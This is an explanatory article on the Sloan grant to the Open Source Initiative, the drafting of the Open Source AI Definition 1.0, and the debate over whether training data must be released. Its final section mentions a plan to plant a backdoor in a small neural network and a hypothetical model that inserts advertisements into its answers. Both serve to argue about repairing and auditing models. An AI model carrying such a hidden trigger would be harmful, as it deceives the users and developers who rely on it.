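# The Sloan Foundation Grant and the Open Source AI Definition

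## The grant and OSI's other income

The Open Source AI Definition sets criteria for when a developer may call an artificial intelligence (AI) system "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a small American nonprofit, published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American foundation that mainly funds science, technology and economics, paid for part of the work with a grant of $249,150. Companies and individual donors also paid for part of it.

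### Open source software and AI systems

Source code is the readable instructions that make up a program, and a licence is the legal permission for other people to use that code. An open source licence lets anyone use the program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. Linux Voice, a British magazine, dated the term to the late 1990s, when a group of people concluded that "free software" made the public think of getting something for nothing. They coined "open source" and started OSI in 1998. OSI maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of criteria for licences, and decides which licences meet it. Businesses could then tell in advance whether they had permission to work with a piece of code. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, credits the definition with laying the groundwork for much of the software behind the internet, such as Linux and Apache.

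An AI system has parts that ordinary software lacks. Its developers write code that repeatedly tests a large set of numbers against training data (text, images or other material) and adjusts them to improve the output. The final numbers are called weights. Other code runs the finished model by passing a user's input through the weights and returning an answer. Someone who downloads a model usually receives the weights and the code for running it, but often neither the training code nor the data.

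The Open Source Definition requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". That form is obvious for a word processor, but nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and reading them gives little idea of why the model behaves as it does. Stefano Maffulli (2025), in *What is Open Source AI*, a set of slides from his time as OSI's executive director, explained that AI is not "programmed", so OSI did not know what the preferred form was. A developer can release weights under a licence that permits any change but withhold everything that produced them, so people who want to change the model may lack the material to do so. Whether that material must include the training data became the main dispute over the Open Source AI Definition.

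### The Sloan grant

The Sloan Foundation's short public record of the grant, *Open Source Initiative* (2024), lists it as G-2024-22486. Sloan gave OSI $249,150 in 2024 to help develop an Open Source AI Definition "supported by a diverse set of stakeholders". Maffulli was the investigator, the person in charge of the funded work. Sloan placed the grant in the "Trust in AI" initiative and the Exploratory Grantmaking in Technology sub-program.

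Both labels suggest a trial investment. The Sloan Foundation uses "Initiative" for limited, targeted spending outside its other programs, sometimes as a first step towards a new program. Arizona State University's *Exploratory Grantmaking in Technology*, a funding notice for researchers, describes the sub-program's goal as finding new sectors, tools and methods that mainstream funders may not yet support. Two other 2024 grants with both labels were much smaller. Sloan's entry *Santa Fe Institute* (2024) lists $45,200 for a workshop on how research disciplines engage with AI, and *The Aspen Institute* (2024) lists $25,000 towards a meeting on the second-order effects of AI.

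The OSI grant looks modest, however, compared with Sloan's spending on open source in universities. The foundation's entry *St. Louis University* (2024) lists $654,610 for two more years of that university's open source program office, which helps staff and students write and release open source software. Another $750,000, listed under *The Hack Foundation* (2024), went to a network that connects such offices across universities. OSI received about 38% of the first sum and a third of the second, for a definition it meant to apply worldwide.

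The amount is also $850 below a threshold in Sloan's procedures. According to the Sloan Foundation's *Grantmaking Strategy*, the foundation makes grants year-round but approves those above $250,000 only once a quarter, so a smaller grant can move faster. Sloan does not describe a lighter review for smaller grants, but it does consider the amount requested when deciding whether to consult outside experts. In 2025, Sloan made another grant just under the threshold, giving $249,938 to extend the network of university offices, according to a second entry named *The Hack Foundation* (2025). No public document explains how OSI and Sloan arrived at $249,150.

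Sloan invites full proposals only from applicants whose letters of inquiry look promising, and it asks them to specify outputs, outcomes and duration. OSI must therefore have told the foundation in some detail how it would use the money. No published copy of that proposal has been found, nor has a final report on the grant. Sloan's entry for OSI lacks the paragraph on planned work that appears in its entries for the two larger university grants.

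The nearest substitute is the Open Source Initiative's own report on the drafting process, which mentions Sloan twice. In late 2023 OSI held its drafting workshops in person, and people who could not travel complained that this excluded them. OSI cites this complaint as one reason it asked Sloan to support "a global outreach effort". The second mention concerns Rahmat Akintola, who leads programs in Accra for Women in Machine Learning and Data Science. Do Big Good, a consultancy hired by OSI, contacted organisations like hers in sub-Saharan Africa. Akintola joined a working group and later presented the draft at an AI conference in Dakar, and OSI says the Sloan grant funded these steps. OSI's press release of 14 May 2024, *The Open Source AI Definition gets closer to reality*, also lists Sloan first among the sponsors of a series of workshops on five continents.

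The grant paid for wider participation in a project that OSI had already begun in 2022. *OSI Sponsor 2024* (Open Source Initiative, 2024), a prospectus for donors, counts four drafts, six workshops and 18 webinars in 2023 alone, a year in which OSI reported no grant income.

### OSI's accounts, 2023 to 2025

The figures below come from the Open Source Initiative's annual report for 2024, *A year of tremendous progress*, and its *2025 Annual Report*.

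| Thousands of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorships | 353 | 520 | 357 |
| Contributions | 139 | 227 | 204 |
| Membership dues | 23 | 26 | 24 |
| Grants | 0 | 249 | 50 |
| Event revenue | 244 | 33 | 8 |
| Other revenue | 17 | 36 | 24 |
| **Total revenue** | **776** | **1,091** | **667** |
| Staffing | 205 | 202 | 120 |
| Legal and professional fees | 287 | 473 | 655 |
| Travel | 49 | 152 | 95 |
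| Events | 33 | 76 | 23 |
| Marketing and promotion | 69 | 62 | 150 |
| Other costs | 43 | 70 | 86 |
| **Total expenses** | **686** | **1,035** | **1,129** |
| **Net income** | **90** | **56** | **-462** |

OSI's grant income rose from zero to $249,000 in 2024. The Sloan award accounts for all of this, to the nearest thousand dollars, and for about 23% of the year's revenue. Sponsorships brought in more than twice as much, but OSI still finished the year only $56,000 ahead. With the same spending and no grant, it would have lost $193,000.

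OSI's travel spending tripled, from $49,000 to $152,000. Event costs rose from $33,000 to $76,000, and legal and professional fees from $287,000 to $473,000. Together, these increases account for $332,000 of the $349,000 rise in total expenses. They fit a year of workshops on several continents under the guidance of an outside firm. But the accounts do not show which of these costs Sloan paid, and the grant was too small to have covered the whole increase.

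American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which divides costs between programs, management and fundraising. Siviq's *Open Source Initiative*, an online rendering of OSI's return for 2024, lists program costs including $107,950 for travel, $72,170 for conferences and meetings, and $330,420 for fees to outsiders. OSI's note on the fees mentions work on standards, support for the policy program and technical writing. A good part of the rise in fees may therefore have had nothing to do with the Definition. OSI's only employee was its executive director, so most other work would have been recorded as fees.

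The same return lists only one contractor above the $100,000 reporting threshold, D Bryant Group, which OSI paid $114,600 for policy consulting. If the return is complete, OSI paid Do Big Good no more than $100,000 that year, well under half the Sloan grant.

Some of the Sloan money may also be in OSI's balance of unspent donations earmarked for particular purposes, which rose from $253,000 at the end of 2023 to $274,000 a year later. But OSI also holds funds for other projects, including ClearlyDefined, a database of licensing information, and the annual report does not break down the balance.

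None of these figures is audited, since OSI reported on its tax return that it had no audited statements. The figures also differ slightly between versions. ProPublica's *Open Source Initiative*, which collects the tax filings, lists revenue of $1,093,077 and expenses of $1,013,797 for 2024, and OSI attributes part of the difference between versions to cash versus accrual accounting. For 2023, Open Source Initiative's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) put revenue at $786,000, which OSI later lowered to $776,000. That report also grouped most program spending in one line, so the comparison of travel, events and fees depends on OSI's later breakdown of those costs.

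### Company money

In a May 2024 press release, OSI thanked "Google Open Source, Cisco, Amazon and others" for donations to the drafting process, alongside the Sloan grant and gifts from individual members. OSI did not publish how much each company gave. In a brochure from early that year, *Open Source AI Definition 2024 Roadshow* (2024), it invited companies to sponsor the regional meetings at five levels and listed the prices.

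| Tier | Price | Social media mentions | Newsletter promotions | Guest posts on OSI's site OpenSource.net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | $3,000 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Premier | $5,000 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Innovator | $7,000 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Anchor | $10,000 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Program Sponsor | $50,000 | 50 | 12 | 10 |

Every sponsor also got its logo in OSI's annual report and on the project's web page, where sponsors that paid more got larger logos. For $50,000, a company could give a talk at each regional meeting and at All Things Open, the conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, where OSI planned to present version 1.0. It would also be invited to join a panel at the conference. The sample timetable for a meeting set aside three hours for a workshop on the draft and, at the end of the afternoon, half an hour for sponsors' talks and messages of thanks, each lasting ten minutes or less.

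OSI sold sponsors publicity and time on stage. The listed benefits don't include a vote or a right to review the text. OSI's sales pitch was less precise, offering companies "a chance to not just join a conversation, but to lead it". Critics who suspect that sponsors had influence can fairly quote that line, but it is weak evidence about what happened in the drafting.

Companies could also sponsor OSI as a whole, at prices from $5,000 to $100,000 and above. The highest level included four invitations a year to speak at OSI's events and three places at a dinner with its staff and board. The $520,000 of sponsorships in 2024 covers all of OSI's work, including its licence database and policy work, so the accounts don't show how much companies paid towards the Definition. Sloan's contribution was still large by the brochure's standards, since it would have taken five Program Sponsors to match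 it.

### Dependence on industry

The Sloan grant may have made OSI less dependent on the companies whose products the Definition would judge, but OSI did not claim this in its May 2024 press release, which listed Sloan and the companies together as supporters of one process. OSI gave outreach as its reason for approaching Sloan. Whether the grant reduced OSI's dependence has to be judged from OSI's accounts, which can be read in two ways.

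OSI's sponsorship income grew by $167,000 in 2024, the year of the grant, and rose from 45% to 48% of total revenue. The grant kept that share lower than it would otherwise have been. Without it, sponsorships would have made up 62% of the remaining revenue.

The other reading depends on who paid the $244,000 of "event revenue" in 2023, which fell to $33,000 a year later. OSI does not identify the payers. In the tax filings that ProPublica collects, OSI reported only $3,250 of income from services in 2023 and classed nearly everything else as contributions. This would fit if most of the event money came from sponsors and little from ticket sales. If all of it came from companies, their share of revenue would have fallen from 77% to 51%, but the amount they paid would have fallen only from $597,000 to $553,000. Their share would have fallen mainly because total revenue grew, and the Sloan grant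 supplied most of that growth. The truth is probably between the two readings, and "contributions" may include further company gifts. Either way, companies remained OSI's largest known source of income in the year it finished the Definition.

A smaller share of corporate funding would not have satisfied some critics. In October 2024 the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free software projects, urged the community to settle the matter "free from the for-profit corporate interest of AI fervor". It was objecting to the climate around AI, so its objection would apply even to a process with no corporate sponsors.

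The Sloan grant is easy to confuse with separate foundation funding for the Open Forum for AI, a Carnegie Mellon University project on AI policy and a framework for openness in AI. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) joined the forum's founding team in 2024, before version 1.0 of the definition appeared. The forum's backers were the university, the NobleReach Foundation and Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. Sayeed Choudhury, a member of OSI's board, led the forum, and Maffulli and OSI's policy director Deb Bryant took part. But the Sloan award makes up the entire grants line in OSI's 2024 accounts, so that line includes no grant from Omidyar. The partnership continued, and in September 2026 OSI used *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) to join the forum in supporting calls for the United States to develop more open models.

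### After the grant

In a January newsletter, Open Source Initiative's *It's 2025, we're ready for more Open Source!* (2025), Maffulli called 2024 OSI's most generous year ever, admitted to "some churn" among sponsors and hoped for more work with philanthropic organisations. OSI planned to spend 2025 promoting the Definition, with volunteers presenting it at conferences to keep travel costs down. It warned that it might scale back this plan depending on its budget.

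The money did not come, and grants fell to $50,000, from a source that the annual report does not name. Sponsorships fell back to almost exactly their 2023 level. Total revenue was $667,000 and expenses rose to $1.129 million, leaving OSI with a deficit of $462,000 for the year. Its cash fell from $970,000 to $432,000. Sponsorships made up 54% of the reduced revenue, so any independence from sponsors that the Sloan grant had given OSI did not last beyond the grant.

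The Open Source Initiative describes the deficit as a choice by its board to spend reserves on policy work, especially on European standards for software security, and on repairs to the organisation itself, including audits of its processes and the search for a new executive director. It attributes the fall in revenue to weaker sponsorship across the technology industry and to the change of director, and adds that it "pursued limited grant funding". Maffulli had left as executive director, and Duane O'Brien held the post by November 2026, when OSI published *ATO 2026*.

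The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The board could have cut spending and did not, but lower income accounted for $424,000 of the $518,000 by which OSI's result worsened between 2024 and 2025. The largest single part was a $199,000 fall in grants. OSI also understates the rise in its legal and professional fees, which it gives as 30%. Its own table shows them rising from $473,000 to $655,000, or 38%.

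OSI spent $631,025 on programs in 2025, of which $57,924, or about 9%, went to AI. That is less than a quarter of what Sloan alone gave for the Definition in 2024. The AI figure understates OSI's work on AI, because some of the $377,735 spent on policy and standards paid for work on AI law.

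## How the definition was drafted

### The board's constraints

OSI spent 2022 collecting opinions through six podcast episodes and four online panels. In early 2023 it concluded in a report that the traditional approach to software licensing could not cover AI systems. Its staff then proposed to partner organisations a slow drafting process modelled on the public revision of the GNU General Public License, one of the main free software licences. Drafting would run through 2024 and finish in 2025.

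According to the Open Source Initiative's account, the partners all thought this was too slow. They worried that "open source AI" would become a generic label in the meantime, and that European regulators would write their own definition without consulting the community. OSI's board therefore set a deadline of October 2024, when it would meet in Raleigh. The board also required the Definition to have support from developers, deployers and end users of AI, and from "subjects", meaning people affected by a system they didn't choose to use, such as someone refused a loan. The Definition also had to come with real examples of AI systems that met it.

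The board required examples of existing systems that met the Definition, which limited how strict it could be. A rule that no existing system satisfied would have failed this requirement, even if it was right in principle.

Much of the discussion in 2023 took place on a closed mailing list. In *We heard you*, a September 2024 thread on OSI's forum, one participant recalled asking for documentation of roles and procedures and being told that transparency was not a priority. Another replied that the early drafts had been open to public comment online, and that he had wondered why hardly anyone else was commenting.

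### Workshops and the roadshow

In autumn 2023 OSI hired Do Big Good to run what the consultancy calls co-design, a set of methods for drafting a text with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Mer Joyce of Do Big Good led the work. At workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa, participants adapted the four freedoms of free software (to use, study, modify and share a program) to AI systems. Their wording remains in version 1.0. OSI did not ask participants to disclose their names or employers, so outsiders cannot check who wrote it.

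In response to the complaint that in-person workshops excluded people, OSI moved the next phase online and approached Sloan. Do Big Good used the online phase to recruit women, people of colour and people from Asia and the Global South. But OSI also used Sloan's support for a roadshow, which again favours people who can get to a conference.

In February 2024, the Open Source Initiative planned five regional meetings, in Pittsburgh, Paris, Abuja, Mexico City and Hong Kong, before the launch in Raleigh. Its May 2024 schedule listed 16 stops, including a webinar in place of the Abuja meeting and a conference in Buenos Aires instead of Mexico City. One stop was in November, after the launch.

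OSI had also planned a workshop at every regional meeting, but its project timeline, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, lists only two of the 14 events from May to October 2024 as workshops, one in Pittsburgh in May and one on training data in Paris in October. Nine were talks, and the others were a panel, a webinar and the launch. OSI reached more cities than it had planned, but most audiences heard a presentation of the draft instead of working on it. Anyone could still comment on the forum or join the public town halls online, and OSI has posted 21 recordings of the town halls.

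### The February votes

By early 2024 the discussion had stalled over data. OSI tried to restart it by asking small groups which parts of an AI system people need to exercise the four freedoms. It took its list of parts from a pre-release of a Linux Foundation project. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) describes that project as a way to promote completeness and openness in AI models. Cailean Osborne, who co-wrote the paper, also joined a working group.

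There were four groups with 32 listed members in all. Each studied one system:

- **Llama 2**, a language model that Meta released under a restrictive licence with limited scientific detail.
- **BLOOM**, a language model from an open science project, also under a restrictive licence.
- **Pythia**, a set of language models from the nonprofit EleutherAI, under a permissive licence.
- **OpenCV**, an open source library for computer vision.

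Forum participants asked why OSI was studying Llama 2 and BLOOM, whose licences ruled them out, instead of Mistral's openly licensed models. OSI answered that licences did not matter yet, because the groups were only identifying components, and that the votes were similar for all four systems.

Members voted on whether each listed component was necessary to use, study, modify or share the system, so one person could cast up to four votes for a component. Joyce added up the votes from all the groups and compared each total with the mean for all components (μ). The table combines her thresholds with the results in *Report on working group recommendations*, which she posted in March 2024.

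| Total votes | Label | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 2μ or more | Required | Training, validation and testing code; code for running the model; model architecture; weights; supporting libraries and tools |
| 1.5μ to 2μ | Likely required | Data preprocessing code |
| μ to 1.5μ | Maybe required | Training datasets; testing datasets; usage documentation; research paper |
| 0.5μ to μ | Likely not required | Model card (a summary sheet); evaluation code; validation and benchmarking datasets; other data documentation |
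| Below 0.5μ | Not required | Data card; evaluation data and results; model metadata; sample outputs; technical report; code for benchmark tests |

By OSI's count, training datasets received 20 votes: 13 for studying a system, six for modifying it, one for using it and none for sharing it. This split shows a flaw in totaling votes across the four freedoms. A component that people need just to run a model can collect votes under all four, while training data matters mainly for two. But the Definition is supposed to guarantee every freedom, so if nobody can properly study a system without its data, the data should be required no matter how few people need it for sharing.

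OSI required everything ranked "likely required" or higher and nothing below that. Joyce explained in March that this was a reasonable place for the line because there was "a pretty big drop-off" in votes at that point. OSI later gave a different justification that did not rely on the votes, saying it had drawn the line arbitrarily to test what would happen if training data was not required.

The count was also wrong. In the Open Source Initiative's *We heard you*, Sam Johnston, who was working on an open source AI project, counted 28 votes for training datasets. OSI had counted 20 and at first defended that figure. The difference came from the Llama 2 group, the only group whose members could vote -1 for a component they thought unnecessary. Their negative votes could cancel positive votes from other groups.

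Johnston found that one of the two Meta employees in the Llama 2 group, a lawyer, had voted against requiring data every time. The lawyer's votes looked bad, but the rest of the voting record suggests confusion. By Johnston's count, Stefano Zacchiroli of the Polytechnic Institute of Paris cast more negative votes across all components than any other member, even though he wanted training data to be required for both study and modification. Joyce explained that her team had removed the -1 option after the first group because it made voting too complicated. In *We heard you*, Nick conceded on OSI's behalf that Johnston was right and apologised.

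OSI then counted the negative votes as zero and reported the same results. Johnston's own totals agree with this for training datasets. His 27 totals average about 19.6, so "likely required" would begin at 29.4 votes, and training datasets had 28, two votes short. Johnston listed some kinds of code on several rows, and merging those rows raises the average and widens the gap. So the error did not decide the outcome, but the margin was small enough that the outcome depended heavily on a cut-off that OSI itself calls arbitrary.

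Johnston also found that 16 experts, half the listed membership, had voted for training data under at least one freedom. Zacchiroli described the result as an even split and asked OSI not to present it as consensus. Maffulli agreed that it was not a consensus.

### The review of 13 systems

OSI now had a draft that did not require training data. It wanted to test the hypothesis that this rule would include Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, but still exclude Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. In *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, Mer gave a target of reviewing about ten systems before the end of June 2024. Volunteers signed up to review 13 and did most of the work in May.

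| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (AI2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would pass under another licence | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed for lack of required components | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |
| No published result | Arctic, OpenCV, Viking |

StarCoder2 has a result but does not appear in OSI's list of reviewed systems, and OSI names no reviewer for it.

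Most volunteers could not finish their reviews. They had to find a public document setting out the contents or legal terms of each required component, and often there was none to be found. OSI's weekly update of 3 June 2024 describes further problems. The checklist grouped items that can have separate licences, such as training and validation code. Six of its 11 required components needed terms "compliant" or "conformant" with the Open Source Definition, and reviewers were unsure how to judge this for anything other than software.

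According to town hall slides by the Open Source Initiative (2024), OSI asked the developers to fill in the gaps themselves. LLM360 did, and its two passes are based on a review by its own employee. Three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for EleutherAI. Developers know best where their documents are, but outsiders had little opportunity to notice if those documents were read too generously. This led OSI to the sensible conclusion that it should keep certifying licences and not certify individual AI systems.

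A reply in *Initial Report on Definition Validation* warned that OSI could not properly test its hypothesis if expert volunteers could not find the components. In September, Maffulli nevertheless said the hypothesis was confirmed, though he admitted the exercise was small.

To a considerable extent, OSI fitted the definition to examples it had already chosen. It decided beforehand that Pythia should qualify and Llama 2 should not, then checked that the draft gave those results. Testing a definition on clear cases is reasonable, and the board had asked for examples. But these cases could not settle the dispute over whether to require data, because Llama 2's licence and missing components disqualify it with or without a data requirement. A system whose developer released everything except the data would have been a better test. Maffulli reported that developers who released their training code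 also released their datasets, which suggests that such systems were rare.

If he was right, requiring developers to publish their data would have produced nearly the same list of passes. The main exceptions would be systems like Pythia, whose developer published a dataset it may have had no right to share. The draft therefore passed no system that was obviously not open source among those that volunteers managed to check, but the review did not show that OSI had to drop the data requirement to get that result.

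### Release candidate, Paris workshop and launch

In the spring, Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition on the road* (2024) still gave June as the date for the release candidate, the near-final text. OSI published it in early October but kept the launch date, which left the public less than a month to examine the text instead of the planned four or so.

Eighteen experts on data and open source AI, from 15 countries, met in Paris on 10 and 11 October. OSI organised the meeting because training data had become the most contentious part of the draft definition. Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European think tank, had written a draft white paper for them to discuss. On the first day, the participants collected ideas for handling data that is open, public, obtainable or impossible to share, and voted on priorities. On the second, small groups wrote proposals on the design, licensing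 and regulation of datasets. The workshop came too late to reopen the main question, and the white paper went out for further comment in early November, after version 1.0 had appeared. OSI said that the release did not depend on the paper.

OSI counts more than 50 volunteers from about 30 countries over the whole process. The OpenCV group alone had members from Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Botswana and Ethiopia. OSI estimates that 31% of the volunteers were developers of open source AI, 46% deployers and 90% end users. Over 30% were women, transgender or nonbinary people, and over 40% were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. OSI also says that nearly all the volunteers qualified as "subjects", since AI developers had probably used their data somewhere, but this does not make them representatives of people harmed by AI decisions.

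OSI had also aimed to have at least five representatives from each of six groups endorse version 1.0. The groups were system creators, licence creators, regulators, licensees, end users and subjects. The list of endorsers at launch had 21 institutions, sorted under headings that differed from these groups.

| Heading in the launch list | Institutions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | EleutherAI, LLM360, Common Crawl |
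| Deployers | 5 | Mozilla Foundation, SUSE, Eclipse Foundation |
| End users | 5 | Bloomberg, Nextcloud, the French government's digital directorate |
| Subjects | 2 | Digital Public Goods Alliance, OpenForum Europe |
| Academia | 3 | Carnegie Mellon's open source program office |

The published list of endorsers has no heading for licence creators or regulators, and only two names under "subjects". Some of the 13 individual endorsers may fill these gaps, but OSI did not sort them by group, so the list does not show that OSI met its target. Eight of the 13 had been in the working groups. One of the eight was Zacchiroli, who had called the draft "potentially a good definition" in September but thought the name "open source AI" should require training data. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were not on the list. By the end of the year, over 20 organisations and more than 100 individuals had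 endorsed the definition, according to OSI's *2024 end-of-year review*.

### Criticism of the process

In the launch press release (Open Source Initiative, 2024), OSI's board chair Carlo Piana called the process "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair", but many people on OSI's forum disagreed.

The harshest charge was that companies had captured the process. In *The Missing Third Leg*, a post from September 2024, Sam Johnston argued that OSI had decided to leave out training data before the consultation began. He had transcribed 18 town halls by machine and found that at the first, in January, someone had already suggested that a detailed description of the data might be enough. But the remark he quoted is a question about what level of access people need, which is weak evidence that OSI had already decided. *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* added that OSI had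 let Meta's employees cancel other people's votes, and that the result suited sponsors such as Google. The re-count answers the charge about votes, since training data stayed below the cutoff even after the negative votes were removed.

Criticism of the groups' composition is fairer. Meta employed two of the 32 members, and Google, Intel, Microsoft and Samsung employed one each. The Microsoft employee, Justin Colannino, was also on OSI's board by September, when Open Source Initiative's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024) described his presentation of the draft. Half of the Pythia group worked for Pythia's developer. OSI replied that it had wanted technical expertise from people who build the systems, that participants joined in a personal capacity, and that it gave a role to everyone who volunteered. However, accepting every volunteer does not produce a representative sample,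 and OSI still counted the votes.

Maffulli defended the voting by saying that OSI never meant co-design to be democratic. He said the process was supposed to include a wide range of interests, and the votes only supplied a hypothesis for the next phase. Johnston preferred the "rough consensus" of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. There, a majority cannot simply outvote an objection, but has to consider it and explain why other concerns outweigh it. Maffulli explained in All Things Open's *For the good of us all* and elsewhere why the definition did not require data, but the critics did not accept his reasons, and OSI went ahead on schedule.

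In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) objected on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy that OSI had made the text official too soon, after consulting a tiny sample of the people concerned. The day after the launch, OSI's board faced similar complaints in Raleigh before an audience of about 30. In *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, Brockmeier (2024) reports asking what the board would do about the loss of trust among its traditional supporters. Tracy Hinds said the board had "felt that letdown" but that others had demanded a definition urgently. Sayeed Choudhury pointed to regulators who were starting to use the term without defining it. Thierry Carrez said he sympathized with the dissenters and that the board had started without a strong position. He thought some of the frustration came from long-standing members being only one voice among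 many.

OSI took feedback only in public, which helped transparency, but some companies said they had no time to get an official position approved before the draft changed. Others found the process too open-ended and dropped out.

OSI accepts much of this in its list of lessons. It recommends a clear plan from the start, a mix of online and in-person meetings, better coordination between working groups, and firm rules for maintaining the Definition. It says some participants misunderstood the vote as a form of democratic representation. It also wants a longer timeline next time, with pauses for reflection, which is close to what its staff had proposed in early 2023.

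## The dispute over training data

### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative opens version 1.0 with the four freedoms. To exercise them, people need what OSI calls the "preferred form to make modifications". Most of the text lists what a developer must release as part of that form:

- **Data information.** The developer must describe the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description has to cover all the data, including any that the developer cannot share. It explains where the data came from, what it contains, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, and say where to get it, "including for fee".
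- **Code.** The developer must release the complete source code for training and running the system, under a licence that OSI approves. This includes the code that filtered the data and the settings for training.
- **Parameters.** The developer must release the weights and other configuration settings, under terms that OSI approves. OSI suggests adding copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training.

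A developer cannot avoid the first two requirements by releasing only weights, because "Open Source weights" must come with the same data information and code. OSI asks for "terms" rather than a licence for the weights because it is still unclear whether copyright covers weights.

The "substantially equivalent" test is the vaguest part. In its answers to common questions, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) explains that "skilled person" is a legal term for someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence to do a task, but it does not define "substantially equivalent". People could therefore disagree over whether a rebuilt model must match the original's test scores, its typical answers or even its faults. An identical copy can't be the standard, since OSI points out that even a system's creators struggle to repeat a training run.

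The Open Source Initiative (OSI) also leaves open which data the skilled person may use. In OSI's launch press release, Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, quoted the test as ending "using the same or similar data". Those words are not in version 1.0, but the test cannot work without something like them, because nobody can rebuild a model from data they are not allowed to see. If no similar data exists elsewhere, even a complete description might fail the test.

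### Four kinds of data

OSI's answers divide training data into four classes according to the law that applies to it. For example, a company training a model to suggest diagnoses from doctors' notes might use openly licensed medical articles, pages from health websites, a dataset bought from a publisher, and the private records of one hospital's patients.

| Data | OSI's class | What the company must do, besides describing it | What an outsider gets |
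|---|---|---|---|
| Medical articles | Open: anyone may copy, modify and reshare it | List it and say where to find it; OSI's answers add that the company must share it | The articles |
| Web pages | Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | List it and say where to find it | Whatever is still online |
| Bought dataset | Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | List it and say where to get it | The dataset, at the seller's price |
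| Patient records | Unshareable: the law or another good reason prevents release | Nothing more | A detailed description |

An outsider also gets the weights and all the code. A second hospital could format its own patient records the same way and use them to train the model further or train a new one from scratch. Someone else could leave out the patient records and retrain on the rest of the data. Either approach would produce a useful model similar to the original. But neither outsider could find out whether a particular wrong diagnosis came from a mislabelled record at the first hospital, and both would have to trust the company's description of those records.

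The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) summaries are stricter than the Definition itself. OSI's answers include "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form, and its *How we passed the AI conundrums* likewise asks for all data that a developer can legally make available. Version 1.0 of the Definition contains no such rule. The difference hardly matters for articles that anyone can download, but it matters for data that a company owns and has never published. The company could legally release this data, but the Definition only requires it to provide a description. OSI's summaries therefore make it easy to think, wrongly, that the Definition requires the full training data.

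Sam Johnston, the forum critic who had recounted the votes, complained that OSI divides data into four categories "only to accept any data, or none". *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) quoted this among several objections to the launch. Johnston is right that a developer can qualify without publishing any data, but the categories still affect what the developer must list.

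### Whether data is source code

Security expert Bruce Schneier called the Definition "terrible" in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024). He argued that training data is a neural network's source code because developers use it to program the model. He also wrote, incorrectly, that the Definition allows secret "mechanisms"; version 1.0 requires the complete training code.

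Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition and co-founded OSI, also regards the data as source code. He told Cassel that the original definition already works for AI and that OSI should have published a procedure for applying it.

OSI replies that nobody programs an AI system in the usual sense. People write the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and others can read its source and reliably rebuild it. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, often in ways that its developers can't predict or explain. This difference doesn't settle whether people need the data. The test in the original definition is what a programmer would use to make changes, and a model's developer might use either the weights or the data. Training the existing weights further is enough for many changes, but a serious fault in the dataset may require correcting the data and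 training again from scratch.

In *Training data access*, a thread on OSI's forum, one participant argued that a trained model is not analogous to binary code, the machine-readable form of a program, because the model's calculations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. But binary code also defines its calculations exactly, and programmers still want the source code.

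Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, one of the Definition's most determined opponents, is less sure of the answer than Schneier. He believes public, freely licensed training data is the ideal form for modifying a model. But he finds the relation between data and weights "philosophically much more complicated" than the one between source and binary code. He accepts there may be room for compromise, and expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

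He firmly objects to publishing a "definition" now instead of "recommendations". He argues that once companies rely on version 1.0, OSI will find it nearly impossible to tell them that their systems no longer qualify. That is a good argument for caution, but waiting a decade would have let companies use the label as they liked.

### Repairing and checking a model

Mo Zhou, a developer of the Debian operating system and a member of OSI's Llama 2 group, argued in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024) that if a model starts putting advertisements in its answers, only the original developer can find the cause and produce a clean version. If an open source program shows advertisements, by contrast, anyone can delete the code responsible and recompile it. Zhou calls a model with an open licence and hidden training data "ToxicCandy".

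OSI replies that practitioners don't necessarily use the original data to modify a trained model. An outsider could train the weights further on answers without advertisements, so Zhou goes too far in saying that nobody else could fix the problem. But further training may suppress a behaviour without revealing its cause, and the behaviour may return in situations the new examples did not cover. In their 2025 slides, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, Kooyman and Siewicz therefore want users to be able to retrain a model from scratch. They work for the Free Software Foundation (FSF), an American nonprofit that maintains the definition from which OSI took the four freedoms.

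A deliberate fault would be harder to repair. In 2025 Zhou planned to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger, in a small neural network on a cheap Raspberry Pi computer. People who consider weights the preferred form would then have to remove it by editing the weights. Publishing a dataset would not necessarily expose a backdoor, but it would let other people inspect the data and retrain the model without anything suspicious.

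Access to the data also lets outsiders check what the developer used. Johnston told Cassel that access would help users confirm that a model had not learned from proprietary material and help minorities assess its fairness. OSI thinks a detailed description is enough for people to understand a system's biases. But the developer writes that description, and if the developer leaves out a collection of pirated books, outsiders may have nothing to check the description against.

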